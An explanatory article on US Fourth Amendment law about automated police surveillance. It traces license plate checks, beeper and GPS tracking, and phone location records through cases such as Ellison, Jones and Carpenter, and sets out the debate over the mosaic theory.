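# When Machines Make Lawful Checks at Scale: License Plate Readers, the Mosaic Theory and AI Agents

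## What police may observe without a warrant, and how human effort limited it

Police in the United States may watch a street, read a license plate or look up a court record without a warrant. The law allowing this developed when officers could make only a limited number of checks a day and forgot most of what they saw. Police can now use cameras and databases to make the same checks on everyone who passes, store the results and search them later. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task by taking many steps themselves, can also look up records. American courts and legislatures disagree about whether police may make these automated checks without a warrant, and most of the disagreement concerns the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution.

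### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". It allows a judge to issue a warrant only on probable cause, which means solid grounds for suspecting a crime. If a court classes a police act as a search, the act must be reasonable, which usually means that police need a warrant first. Otherwise the Amendment does not apply, and an officer may do the same thing to anyone without a warrant, suspicion or any other reason.

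For a long time, courts looked for physical entry when deciding whether police had conducted a search. In 1928 the Supreme Court let federal agents tap phone lines without a warrant because the agents had never gone inside the suspect's house or office. *The Two Tests of Search Law*, a 2025 law review article, recounts a 1961 case in which police in Washington pushed a microphone on a metal rod into the wall between a row house used by gamblers and the one next door. The Court found a search because the rod had crossed a fraction of an inch into the gamblers' side, just far enough to touch a heating duct.

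The modern test for whether police have carried out a search comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Katz v. United States* (1967). Federal agents suspected Charles Katz of phoning gambling information to people in other states, so they attached a listening device to the outside of the public phone booth he used. Although the device never entered the booth, the Court ruled that the agents had carried out a search, because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". In a separate opinion, Justice John Marshall Harlan set out the two conditions that judges have applied since. The person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy, and society must be prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable. Katz met both conditions. Anyone could see him through the glass, but he had shut the door to keep out what the Court called "the uninvited ear".

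Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that a conversation cannot be searched or seized and that a test built on privacy would let judges rewrite the Constitution to suit the times. Some Justices still want to overturn *Katz*. The U.S. Supreme Court added to it in *United States v. Jones* (2012), which revived physical intrusion as a separate way to show that a search took place.

Ordinary police observation rests on another passage in *Katz*. Whatever a person "knowingly exposes to the public" gets no Fourth Amendment protection. Any passer-by may look at a parked car, so an officer may too.

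The Court extended this reasoning to information that people hand to companies. In 1976 a man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore and then began making threatening calls to her. She had described the robber's car to police, who spotted one like it in her neighborhood and traced its license plate to Michael Lee Smith. The next day, without a warrant, police had the phone company begin recording the numbers dialed from Smith's home, and one of them was McDonough's. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the majority held that this was not a search, because Smith had voluntarily given the numbers to the company and so had taken the risk that it would tell the police. This rule, which the Court had already applied to bank records, is known as the third-party doctrine.

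Smith's lawyers conceded that a human operator could have told the police whom Smith called. But they argued that the automatic switch was different, because an operator might remember every number, while the switch kept only what the company had programmed it to record, which usually did not include local calls. The majority decided that the company's choice to automate did not change the result. It also decided that it did not matter whether the company actually kept a record, since the company was free to keep one. The 1979 decision concerned one telephone line and one suspect.

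Justice Thurgood Marshall thought this approach was mistaken because people who need a phone have no realistic way to avoid the "risk" that the majority said Smith had accepted. He argued that someone who tells a bank or a phone company a fact for a limited purpose need not expect it to be shared further: "Privacy is not a discrete commodity, possessed absolutely or not at all." He added that if accepting a risk were enough to lose privacy protection, the government could reduce everyone's rights simply by announcing that it would listen to their calls.

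When police violate the Fourth Amendment, the usual remedy is the exclusionary rule, which keeps the evidence, and whatever it led to, out of the trial. The rule has an exception for police who relied in good faith on a warrant that a judge later finds defective, so a defendant can win the Fourth Amendment argument and still go to prison on what police found. The remedy also shapes which cases judges see. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of the law professor Orin Kerr's 2025 book *The Digital Fourth Amendment*, notes that litigated cases typically start when someone who has committed a crime asks a court to suppress evidence. A driver whose plate check turns up nothing has no evidence to suppress, and probably never learns that an officer ran the check.

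### One officer and one plate

On December 31, 2003, Mark Keeley, a police officer in Farmington Hills, Michigan, saw a white van idling beside a shopping center. He parked nearby and typed its plate number into his patrol car's computer, which connected to a state police database called the Law Enforcement Information Network. The database showed that the van belonged to Curtis Ellison, who had an outstanding felony warrant. Keeley called for backup, followed the van and stopped it. Ellison was in the passenger seat, carrying two guns, and prosecutors charged him with possessing a firearm as a felon.

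Keeley said he had checked the van because it stood in a fire lane. The trial judge found that the van was not illegally parked, concluded that Keeley had lacked grounds to run the plate, and excluded the guns. On appeal, the government argued for the first time that an officer needs no grounds to run a plate. Two of the three judges agreed in *United States v. Ellison* (2006), decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states.

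Judge Julia Smith Gibbons, writing for the majority, reasoned that a license plate is not private because the state requires drivers to display it so that police and others can identify the car. The Supreme Court had already refused to protect a car's identification number, which an observer can read through the windshield. Gibbons reasoned that police keep database records for officers on duty to use, and that using a plate number to retrieve other information that is not private is not a search. The computer gave Keeley only information that police could have obtained before. In her words, it "simply allows them to access information more quickly". Because the check was not a search, it did not matter whether the van was illegally parked.

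In her dissent, Judge Karen Nelson Moore accepted that nobody has a privacy interest in the plate number itself, but she was troubled by police using it to look up facts about a person. She complained that the majority had decided this point with almost no evidence. The record did not show what the database held, who could open it, how often it was wrong, or whether an officer could have got the same information before patrol cars had terminals. In her view, the claim that terminals only made checks quicker was an assumption, and she cited research suggesting that they had changed both the amount and the kind of information officers received on the road.

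Moore also worried about officers' discretion and database errors. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1979 that police may not stop cars at random to check licenses, because an officer with no standard to follow can act on a hunch or a prejudice. Moore thought a silent computer check left the officer just as free to choose. She saw signs in the record that Keeley had picked the van because its driver was black, but the majority saw none. On errors, she quoted Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had warned in 1995 that a mistake in the FBI's main crime database, then open to some 71,000 agencies, "spreads nationwide in an instant".

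Real cases have since borne out that fear. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* opens with Randal Reid, whom facial recognition software wrongly matched to a purse thief in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. A detective used the match to get an arrest warrant and did not tell the judge about the software. Months later an officer in Georgia arrested him, apparently after running his license through a warrant database even though he was driving lawfully. Reid spent six days in jail.

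New Jersey's highest court, applying its own state constitution, had already ordered the police to reprogram their terminals so that a random plate check would show personal details only if the first result gave a reason to look further, such as a report that the car was stolen. Other federal appeals courts, by contrast, had already ruled that drivers have no privacy interest in their plates. Lawyers still rely on *Ellison*, which the South Carolina Attorney General (2026) cited in a February brief to the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

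### What kept the number of checks down

Neither opinion in *Ellison* limited how many plates an officer may run, and in 2003 few people would have thought to ask for a limit. If Keeley had typed one plate a minute through an eight-hour shift, he would have checked 480 cars and done no other police work, and the town would have paid a day's wages for it. A week later, he could not have said where most of the cars had been. Following people cost even more. Kerr points out that before digital tracking the police could not feasibly follow one person day and night for years, so there was little need for a legal rule on whether they were allowed to.

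The Supreme Court had encountered the effect of such limits in a case under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records. A CBS correspondent and a press association asked the FBI for the criminal record, or rap sheet, of Charles Medico, whose family company a state commission had linked to organized crime. The FBI held rap sheets on more than 24 million people. The reporters wanted only the arrests and convictions already on public record in courthouse files, and the appeals court thought Medico could have little privacy left in those facts.

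In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the reporters. It found "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by a diligent search of courthouses and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The Court observed that nobody would have needed the Freedom of Information Act to get the facts if they had been freely available. It also noted that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries even though each event in them was public. The protection people get from records being scattered is called "practical obscurity", a phrase the government had used in the case.

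Privacy lawyers often cite the decision, which supports the idea that a compilation can harm someone when no single item in it would. But the Court was interpreting a statute, and it said in a footnote that whether the Constitution protects an interest in privacy is a different question. The ruling also concerned what the FBI must give to outsiders. Police and prosecutors remained the main users of rap sheets, so the ruling kept Medico's record from CBS but not from detectives.

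Harry Surden's *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) generalizes this observation. Laws, prices, social norms and physical obstacles can all stop people from doing what others don't want them to do. A landowner, for example, can rely on trespass law or build a fence. People build fences on purpose, but many obstacles exist only because technology has not yet removed them. Surden calls these latent structural constraints.

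His example is paper court files, which contained social security numbers and bank details and were open to anyone. To find these details, a person had to go to the records office, ask a clerk for the boxes and read through what might be thousands of pages. Society didn't need a law against searching the files for strangers' secrets while so few people had the time to do it.

Surden then borrows a definition from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, for whom a person has a right when other people have a duty to hold back. If effort or expense makes other people hold back just as reliably, Surden argues, the person has something that works like a right, although no statute mentions it. It even has an advantage over a legal right, because it stops the act beforehand, while a law mostly threatens punishment afterwards. But it can vanish when a machine makes the act easy, with the same effect as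 if a legislature had repealed a privacy law, though no one has voted. On this account, the time it took to type in a plate number gave a driver in 2003 some real protection against constant checks.

Surden does not want to rebuild every lost barrier, because the effort and expense of searching blocked harmless and useful searches along with intrusive ones. He wants lawmakers to ask which barrier a technology lowers, which unwanted conduct that barrier had held back, and which new rule could stop that conduct and leave the rest alone. His claim that society relied on the barrier is the harder part of the argument, because by his own account such reliance is often an accident of the state of technology, not a decision. If so, the law's silence about mass checking was not a decision to allow it, but it is also awkward to call that silence a decision to forbid it.

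### When the checks become cheap

Many judges would say that the permission to observe without a warrant means the same thing even when labor and cost no longer limit what police can learn from it. Justice William Rehnquist expressed this view in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Knotts* (1983), a case about a radio beeper that helped police follow a car: "We have never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality". On this view, the Fourth Amendment forbids a kind of act, so if an officer who reads one plate invades nobody's privacy, a thousand readings don't either.

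There are practical reasons for this view too. A rule based on the total number of observations would need a numerical limit, and officers could not tell which observation exceeded it. Quick checks also find people whom the police have good cause to arrest, as Keeley's did. And a camera that reads every plate does not select drivers by race, which meets one of Moore's objections to the officer at the keyboard, though it does not correct errors in the database and exposes many more drivers to them.

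The rival view, known as the mosaic theory, is that police actions that are not searches individually can together amount to one. Kerr proposes a middle position called equilibrium-adjustment. He argues that courts should normally apply the old rule to a new tool, but can tighten the rule when a technology dramatically expands the government's power. They can also loosen it when technology helps criminals. Both adjustments aim to restore the earlier balance. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* objects that this does not specify how large the change must be before a court adjusts the rule. Kerr's own judgments support this objection. He agrees that phone location records let police follow people far more cheaply than any team of officers could, but he still thinks the Supreme Court acted too soon when it protected those records.

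## Tracking one car: the beeper, the GPS device and the mosaic theory

### One trip with a beeper

Rehnquist's remark about police efficiency comes from a case that began when the manufacturer 3M told a Minnesota narcotics investigator that a former employee, Tristan Armstrong, had been stealing chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Officers watched Armstrong, who was now buying similar chemicals from a supplier in Minneapolis and delivering them to Darryl Petschen. With the supplier's consent, they hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a five-gallon drum of chloroform, which the supplier then sold to Armstrong.

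The officers followed the drum by eye and by radio, first to Petschen's house and then, in Petschen's car, across the state line into Wisconsin. Petschen started driving evasively, so they stopped following him by eye, and at about the same time they lost the signal. An hour later a receiver in a helicopter picked it up again. The drum had stopped at a cabin near Shell Lake, about 100 miles from Minneapolis, where a man named Knotts lived. After watching the cabin on and off for three days, the officers got a warrant and found a drug laboratory inside.

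In *Knotts*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that tracking the drum was not a search. Anyone on the road could have seen where Petschen drove, so he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements "from one place to another". Rehnquist compared the beeper to a searchlight, which a 1927 case had allowed officers to shine on a boat. He admitted that the officers had lost the car and could not have found the cabin with their eyes alone, but he reasoned that a police car could have followed Petschen all the way.

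Knotts's lawyer warned that on this reasoning the police could watch any citizen around the clock without a judge knowing. The majority answered that there was little sign of such abuse, and that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever appeared, there would be "time enough then" to decide whether different principles applied.

### Twenty-eight days with a GPS device

In 2004 a task force of FBI agents and Washington police began investigating Antoine Jones, a local nightclub owner, for dealing cocaine. Leaders of drug rings usually keep away from the drugs, so the investigators wanted to connect Jones to the house where the ring stored them. They tapped his phone and pointed a camera at the club's front door. They also followed him, but one agent later testified that this was hard to keep up because a suspect may notice that the same vehicle is always nearby.

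In 2005 a judge gave the government a warrant to put a GPS tracker on the Jeep that Jones drove. The warrant required agents to attach it within ten days and inside the District of Columbia, but they attached it on the eleventh day, in a Maryland parking lot. Because the agents had broken both conditions, the government had to argue that it had never needed a warrant.

The tracker located the Jeep to within 50 to 100 feet and sent its position to a government computer every seven seconds while the Jeep was moving. In 28 days it produced more than 2,000 pages of data, and the agents went back once to change the battery. Prosecutors matched this record against Jones's phone calls. When he told an associate he would be there in ten minutes, the Jeep would soon appear at a house in Fort Washington, Maryland, where police later found 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash. The government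 had no evidence of a drug deal in which Jones took part. The first jury could not agree on the conspiracy charge, but a second convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to life in prison.

The trial judge, relying on *Knotts*, had excluded only the data recorded while the Jeep was in the garage next to Jones's home. In *USA v. Lawrence Maynard* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, overturned Jones's conviction but not that of Maynard, his club manager. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for all three judges, held that the month of tracking, taken as a whole, was a search. Kerr named this reasoning the "mosaic theory" that day in a Volokh Conspiracy blog post, *D.C. Circuit Introduces “Mosaic Theory” Of Fourth Amendment*. The phrase came from the government's arguments in national security cases, where officials refuse to release harmless-looking facts because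 an enemy could piece them together.

Courts usually judge each police act on its own, which Kerr calls the sequential approach. When an officer in an apartment moves a suspicious stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a court asks separately whether moving the stereo was a search and whether writing down the number was. If no single act was a search, the whole series is lawful. Under the mosaic theory, a judge may also consider the series as one act.

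Suppose that police track a woman's car for four weeks. On the first Monday she parks at a medical building for four hours. She might work there, or have driven a friend to an appointment. But the car returns for four hours on Wednesday and Friday, and keeps this schedule all month. Many kidney patients have dialysis three times a week for about four hours, so anyone reading the log can guess that she has kidney disease, which she may have hidden from her employer. A judge following the sequential approach considers the twelve stops one at a time. An officer across the street could lawfully have noted any of them, so recording each stop was not a search, and neither was compiling the log. A judge following the mosaic theory asks whether the woman could reasonably expect that nobody would have the complete log.

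Ginsburg's answer depended on what strangers are likely to see. In 2000 the Supreme Court had ruled that a border agent searched a bus passenger's bag by squeezing it, because passengers expect other people to move their bags but not to squeeze them to find out what is inside. Ginsburg applied the same test to driving. He asked whether Jones should have expected anyone to follow him for a month, not whether someone could lawfully do so, and put the chance of a stranger doing it at "essentially nil". Rehnquist had used a different test, under which it was enough that a police car could have followed Petschen, even though it did not.

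He then answered the objection that each trip had been in plain view. Relying on the rap sheet case, *Reporters Committee*, he argued that a month of trips reveals habits that no single journey does, the difference between "a day in the life and a way of life". An observer learns little about a woman from her visit to a gynecologist, but would interpret it differently if she went to a baby supply store a few weeks later. He pointed out that the prosecutors had asked the jury to convict Jones on this kind of evidence, promising in their opening statement to show how "the pattern developed".

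The prosecutors' reliance on the pattern is good evidence that a month of trips reveals more than the individual trips do, but it doesn't prove that the pattern was private. Detectives have always built cases from small lawful observations. Kerr notes that until *Maynard*, courts regarded this as good police work and a proper way to gather the grounds for a warrant.

The government objected that Ginsburg's logic would also forbid officers to watch a suspect in person for long periods. He replied that the government had not named a single investigation that his ruling would affect, because officers could rarely afford to watch anyone for so long. He quoted a former Los Angeles police chief, who had written in 1954 that constant close surveillance cost more than any department could pay. Ginsburg wrote that another month of GPS tracking cost "effectively zero". He left open whether a month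 of human surveillance would be a search. That was prudent, but it left the government's objection partly unanswered.

Ginsburg still had to explain why *Knotts* did not decide the case. Three other federal appeals courts had already allowed GPS tracking without a warrant because they thought the *Knotts* majority had left open only the question of mass surveillance. Ginsburg reread the *Knotts* brief, in which the lawyer had warned about 24-hour surveillance of "any citizen", and concluded that the open question was whether police could watch one person for a long time. License plate cameras raise both questions, because they record everyone who passes and can keep the results.

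The government asked the full court to reconsider in its *Appellee's Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, but the court refused, with four judges dissenting. According to Kerr's summary on the Volokh Conspiracy, Judge David Sentelle argued that a driver's expectation of privacy on a public road is zero under *Knotts*, and that a month of zeros still adds up to zero. That argument works only if the court is adding up the privacy of each trip rather than what the police learn, since twelve stops that are uninformative individually can together reveal a diagnosis.

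### Nine votes for Jones, on different grounds

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine Supreme Court Justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, but they disagreed about why. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of them, relied on the attachment of the tracker to the car. A car is one of the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects, and the government had "physically occupied private property for the purpose of obtaining information". Scalia distinguished the beeper in *Knotts*, which was already in the drum when the suspects acquired it, so the police had not intruded on their property. Because he found a trespass in *Jones*, he did not need to decide whether a month of tracking would be a search without one.

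Justice Samuel Alito, joined by three other Justices, agreed with the result but called the reasoning "highly artificial". He argued that attaching a tracker reveals nothing until someone uses it, and that the majority had not held that using it was a search in itself. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Rules Attaching GPS Device to Car Is a Search* recounts his hypothetical in which the government persuades carmakers to build a tracker into every car. Scalia's rule would then protect nobody. The rule also does not restrain a camera on a pole, which never touches the car.

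Scalia and Alito also argued about whether police in 1791 could have done anything comparable. Scalia thought a constable hiding in a coach to follow its owner's movements was a reasonable comparison. Alito replied that this would have needed "either a gigantic coach, a very tiny constable, or both". The law review essay *The Drug Dealer, the Narc, and the Very Tiny Constable* takes its title from that reply.

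Alito preferred to apply the *Katz* test to the tracking itself, and he accepted *Knotts* for short trips. But he reasoned that people had never expected the police to record every movement of a car for weeks when investigating an ordinary crime, and that for the most part the police could not have done it. He concluded that long-term GPS tracking was a search for most offenses. He did not say when tracking became a search, but wrote that "the line was surely crossed before the 4-week mark", and he suggested that the answer might differ for extraordinary crimes.

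Scalia found Alito's approach much harder to apply than a rule about trespass. He asked why four weeks of tracking was surely too long, and why a large cocaine ring was not extraordinary enough to justify it. He also asked about tracking someone suspected of selling stolen electronics for two days, or a suspected terrorist for six months. He noted that no precedent made the definition of a search depend on the crime under investigation. Alito's opinion gave no method for answering these questions, and Scalia was right that a court would have to invent one. But Scalia accepted that tracking without a trespass might also be unconstitutional, and that the Court might have to face these questions in a later case.

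Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave Scalia's opinion its fifth vote and wrote separately to agree with Alito about long-term tracking. She thought short-term tracking needed careful scrutiny too. A GPS record can show visits to a psychiatrist, a union meeting or a mosque, and the government can keep the record and search it years later. Because the tracking is cheap and secret, it avoids the usual limits on police abuse, which she listed in a phrase from an earlier case as "limited police resources and community hostility". She would ask whether people expect the government to be able to learn their beliefs and habits "more or less at will". She also questioned the third-party doctrine, since people now give information to companies during almost any errand.

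Five Justices had therefore said that long-term GPS tracking was a search even without a trespass. Concurring opinions do not bind other courts, so *Knotts* and the sequential approach remained the law. But the FBI's general counsel told a law school audience that the concurrences had caused turmoil inside the bureau, and ABC News reported that the ruling had led the FBI to turn off 3,000 trackers.

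### Cost as a legal line

Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", much as Surden had argued five years earlier. Priscilla Smith (2013), in *Much Ado about Mosaics*, contends that the five Justices' real concern was the sudden loss of this protection, and that the mosaic metaphor had distracted lawyers from it. She would therefore apply the Justices' reasoning only to technology that runs without an individual controlling it. But she would not always require a long record, since learning of one sensitive meeting could be a serious intrusion if the surveillance discouraged people from holding such meetings.

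If the problem is that surveillance has become too cheap, a court could try to measure the change in cost. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston, a lawyer, and Ashkan Soltani, a technologist, estimated that a team of five officers costs about $250 an hour to follow a suspect on foot and $275 in cars, while a beeper cuts the cost to a little over $100. A GPS tracker used for 28 days costs about 36 cents an hour. Tracking a phone through its carrier costs from a few cents to a few dollars an hour, depending on the carrier. As a rule of thumb, they proposed that a new method violates expectations of privacy if it is at least ten times cheaper than the method it replaces.

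The rule fits the two Supreme Court cases. A car pursuit costs less than three times as much as the beeper in *Knotts*, but several hundred times as much as the GPS tracker in *Jones*. The rule would also spare judges from counting days in each investigation, because a court could calculate a technique's cost once and classify it for all cases.

But the result depends heavily on how the court does the calculation. Almost all of the cost of GPS tracking is in attaching the device, so the hourly cost falls as tracking continues, from about $10 over one day to 36 cents over four weeks. On these figures, GPS tracking becomes ten times cheaper than a car pursuit after about nine hours, and ten times cheaper than a beeper after most of a day. Alito's problem of when tracking becomes a search remains, but the rule at least produces an answer.

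The rule works less well when costs fall gradually. If one new method is nine times cheaper than the last and the next is nine times cheaper again, neither meets the tenfold threshold, although together they reduce the cost by a factor of 81. A court could avoid this by always comparing with officers on foot, but then it would also have to question techniques that nobody finds troubling. Keeley's patrol car terminal in *Ellison* was probably more than ten times cheaper than sending someone to a records office to look up a single van. And some of the worst intrusions are expensive, such as wiretaps, which are searches even though agents have to sit and listen to them.

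A large fall in cost therefore seems more useful as a reason for a court to reconsider an old permission than as a test of whether a particular act is a search. But unlike a rule that looks at each check separately, a rule based on cost per person would become stricter as surveillance spreads, because the more people a camera network records, the less it costs to follow each one. Bankston and Soltani's examples do not show this advantage because they involve one suspect at a time.

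### What goes into the mosaic

Once a court accepts that a series of lawful acts can be a search, it has to decide which acts belong to the series. Kerr (2012) argues in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that courts can't do this coherently. He imagines the Supreme Court setting the limit at seven days of GPS tracking.

If police programmed a tracker to switch on for only one hour a day, after 28 days a judge would have to decide whether they had tracked the car for 28 days or 28 hours. Police might also track a suspect for five days, drop the case, and track him for three more days when they reopen it years later. State officers might track someone for five days and federal agents, in a separate investigation, for five more. In each case, the judge would have to decide whether to add the two periods together. If a single team used GPS for six days, phone records for three and officers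 in cars for one, the total could be ten days or six. Real investigations raise these problems too. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, departed from *Maynard* and allowed 60 hours of GPS tracking in *United States v. Cuevas-Perez* (2011), but the Supreme Court set the ruling aside after *Jones*.

Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, has proposed a model statute that, as Kerr describes it, would require police to have different levels of justification for surveillance of different lengths, with thresholds such as 20 minutes and 48 hours. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but officers would know in advance what justification they needed. Kerr objects that this is a statute and not a reading of the Constitution, so even the mosaic theory's most detailed supporter has not said how judges should apply it. Kerr is right about Slobogin's proposal, but judges do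 sometimes set numerical limits under the Fourth Amendment. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled that after an arrest without a warrant, a judge must generally review the grounds within 48 hours.

A limit on the number of days does not settle cases with two agencies or several methods, and Kerr's criticism is strongest here. If separate agencies' days aren't added together, police can divide the tracking and never reach the limit. If they are, an officer may conduct an illegal search without knowing that someone else has already used up the time. Kerr also asks whether collecting data creates a mosaic by itself or only once someone analyzes the data. Courts have traditionally regulated how police obtain information and left them free to study it afterwards. The question is hard to avoid with a database that grows every day, whether or not anyone searches it.

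Kerr also has doubts about the underlying standard. Ginsburg asked what a stranger would see, Alito asked what people expect of the police, and Sotomayor asked how much the government could learn at will. These tests can give different answers. Kerr doubts Alito's test most, because few people know what the police do. Many get their ideas from television, so a popular detective series featuring advanced equipment could reduce everyone's constitutional rights.

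The mosaic theory also leaves the remedy unclear. If police track a car for ten days when the limit is seven, and see evidence of a crime on the second day, a court could exclude all the evidence or only what came from the last three days. Excluding the evidence from the second day punishes the police for something that was lawful when they did it. If the court keeps that evidence, the defendant may gain nothing from proving that a search took place. In one Michigan case, police had put trackers on three cars that three drug suspects shared, for periods ranging from two days to two months. Kerr asks which of the suspects could challenge the tracking, and of which car. Since officers could not have known where the limit lay, a court might also excuse them for acting in good faith and let the prosecution use everything.

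His objection about warrants is weaker. A warrant must describe the place police will search, and a month of someone's movements doesn't happen in one place. But the judge in Jones's case had issued a warrant for a tracker on one particular Jeep. If the agents had attached it on time and in the right city, the case would probably never have reached the Supreme Court.

Some of the theory's supporters made little attempt to answer such questions. Priscilla Smith and her co-authors wrote in 2011 that solving these puzzles "is why we have judges". Kerr thought it telling that experts who favored the theory would not explain how to apply it. He also worried that court rulings would discourage legislatures from acting. Congress passed a law regulating the recording of dialed numbers in 1986, after *Smith v. Maryland*, but several bills on location tracking stalled after *Jones*. He admitted that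 this was thin evidence, since bills stall for many reasons.

Kerr proposes an all-or-nothing rule, like the one in *Katz*, where the Supreme Court treated any bugging of a call from the phone booth as a search, however brief. If GPS tracking has given the police too much power, he argues, the Court should overrule *Knotts* and make all such tracking a search. If not, it should leave *Knotts* alone. Either way, courts would not have to decide how much tracking adds up to a search. But if the Court overruled *Knotts*, officers would need to justify following one drum of chloroform on one trip as fully as a month of surveillance, which may be more protection than anyone needs.

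David Gray and Danielle Keats Citron, who are on the other side of the debate, propose a similar structure in *A Technology-Centered Approach to Quantitative Privacy* (2012). They would have courts ask whether a technology is capable of broad and indiscriminate surveillance. If it is, the Fourth Amendment would govern its use, even if the police used it only briefly in a particular case. This removes the incentive for police to stop a day short of a time limit, and the test does not depend on what the public has seen on television.

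The difficulty is deciding what counts as one technology. The same license plate camera can automatically alert police when it reads a plate on a list of wanted vehicles (a hotlist alert) and feed a database showing where every driver has been for months. If a court judges the camera as a whole, police might need a warrant to learn that a stolen car has just gone by. If it judges the alert and the database separately, it has to divide up a technology, much as Kerr's critics have to divide up an investigation.

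The ruling did not end the case against Jones. Investigators had also used court orders, which require less evidence than a warrant, to get four months of location records from his phone company without touching his phone. After losing in the Supreme Court, the prosecutors set out to try him again with those records in place of the GPS data.

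## Phone location records: Carpenter and Chatrie

The Supreme Court first ruled on phone company records like the ones in Jones's case in 2018. A phone contacts nearby antennas, called cell sites, several times a minute even when nobody is using it, and the phone company records the antenna and the time. These records are called cell-site location information (CSLI). Police using these records don't have to plant a device or choose a suspect in advance, because the company has already recorded roughly where every customer's phone has been.

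### Four months of one man's movements

In 2011 police arrested four men suspected of robbing Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores in Detroit. One of them confessed that the group had robbed nine stores in Michigan and Ohio over four months. He named 15 accomplices and gave the FBI some of their phone numbers. Prosecutors then obtained court orders for the location records of several suspects, including Timothy Carpenter. The federal Stored Communications Act allowed such orders without probable cause if there were reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to an investigation.

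One order covered 152 days of records from the carrier MetroPCS, which produced 127 days. Another covered seven days from Sprint, whose network Carpenter's phone had used in Ohio, and Sprint produced two. Together the companies supplied 12,898 location points, an average of 101 a day. Each point placed the phone only within a wedge-shaped area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The points were still precise enough for an FBI agent to draw maps showing the phone near four of the robberies when they happened. Seven accomplices also testified that Carpenter was the leader, and he was sentenced to more than 100 years in prison.

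In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that obtaining the records was a search and that the government should have had a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, adopted the view of the five Justices in *Jones* who had objected to long-term tracking. He wrote that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", even though others can see many of them.

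Roberts thought phone location records were more intrusive than a GPS device on a car, because people carry their phones into places where they can't take their cars, such as homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Agents had to choose Jones before they could track him, whereas phone companies recorded the locations of about 400 million devices and kept the data for up to five years. Police could therefore reconstruct the past movements of someone they had just begun to suspect.

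The government relied mainly on the third-party doctrine, arguing that Carpenter had given his location to the phone companies just as Michael Lee Smith had given them the numbers he dialed. Roberts answered that dialed numbers and bank records reveal far less than a log of someone's movements. He also wrote that phone users don't share their location in the usual sense, since a phone creates the records automatically and the only way to prevent this is to disconnect it. He distinguished phone companies from a nosy neighbor because they "are ever alert, and their memory is nearly infallible". The majority in *Smith v. Maryland* had taken the opposite view, treating an automatic switch as no different from a human operator.

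At the end of the opinion, Roberts wrote that the records deserved protection because they revealed a great deal about people, were deep, broad and comprehensive, and were collected automatically in a way that phone users could not avoid. He had also stressed how little effort the police needed to get them. But he did not explain how much weight each factor should have, or whether a court could find a search when only some were present.

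Roberts set several limits on the ruling. In a footnote, the majority held that obtaining seven days of CSLI was a search and left open whether police could get a shorter period without a warrant. The seven days came from the order to Sprint, although Sprint had handed over only two days of records. Roberts also declined to rule on tower dumps, in which police obtain a list of every phone that connected to one cell site during a given period. Police could still act without a warrant in emergencies such as bomb threats and child abductions. He also wrote that the ruling did not call into question "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras". A license plate reader is a camera, but a database of its sightings is more like the phone company's log, and Roberts did not say which comparison should count.

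Justice Anthony Kennedy, in dissent, called the line between location records and other business records "unprincipled and unworkable". He pointed out that police could still obtain, without a warrant, a record of every credit card purchase a person had made over months, but would need one for a week of records placing that person within several hundred city blocks.

### What lower courts did with the factors

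Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, coded all 857 federal and state judgments that applied *Carpenter* through March 2021 to learn how judges were using Roberts's factors (Tokson 2021, *The Impact of Carpenter v. United States in the Lower Courts*). In 399 of them, the judges seriously applied the ruling to a disputed search. They decided 144 of these, or 36 percent, on the good-faith exception, without asking whether a search had taken place. In most of these 144 cases, officials had obtained phone records without a warrant before the Supreme Court ruled against the practice, so the defendants gained nothing from the ruling. Judges still decided roughly 30 percent of cases on the exception in 2020 and 2021.

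In 217 decisions, judges said whether there had been a search, and in 129 of these they discussed at least one *Carpenter* factor. They mentioned the amount of data in 116 decisions and its revealing nature in 93, and both factors correlated strongly with the result. In *United States v. Trice*, for example, police hid a camera near a suspect's apartment door and recorded four short clips over six hours. The Sixth Circuit found no search, partly because four clips were far less than months of phone tracking. In 61 decisions, judges considered whether people had disclosed their data automatically, and this factor counted against the defendant in 83 percent of them. Judges seldom mentioned the cost of surveillance, but when they did, it usually influenced the outcome.

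The number of people a technique affects, the feature of *Carpenter* closest to mass surveillance, made almost no difference in later cases. Judges rarely discussed it, and several rejected it outright. This is understandable in a criminal trial, where defendants may complain only about violations of their own rights.

These counts show what judges wrote, which may differ from what persuaded them. Tokson found that judges often discussed the factors behind their decision and left out others, even ones that supported the same result. A judge who has already decided against a defendant can easily mention that the police collected little data, which would produce some of the correlation. The statistics are better evidence of which arguments judges consider respectable than of how the next case will turn out.

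*The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020) used an earlier version of the same database to count how courts regarded the mosaic theory. Only seven of more than 600 decisions citing *Carpenter* used the phrase or a variant of it. But of the 139 opinions that applied *Carpenter* to a new question, 71 considered how much data the government had collected, and none of the other 68 rejected considering it. Including the opinions that named the theory, Tokson counted about 73 in its favor and 3 against.

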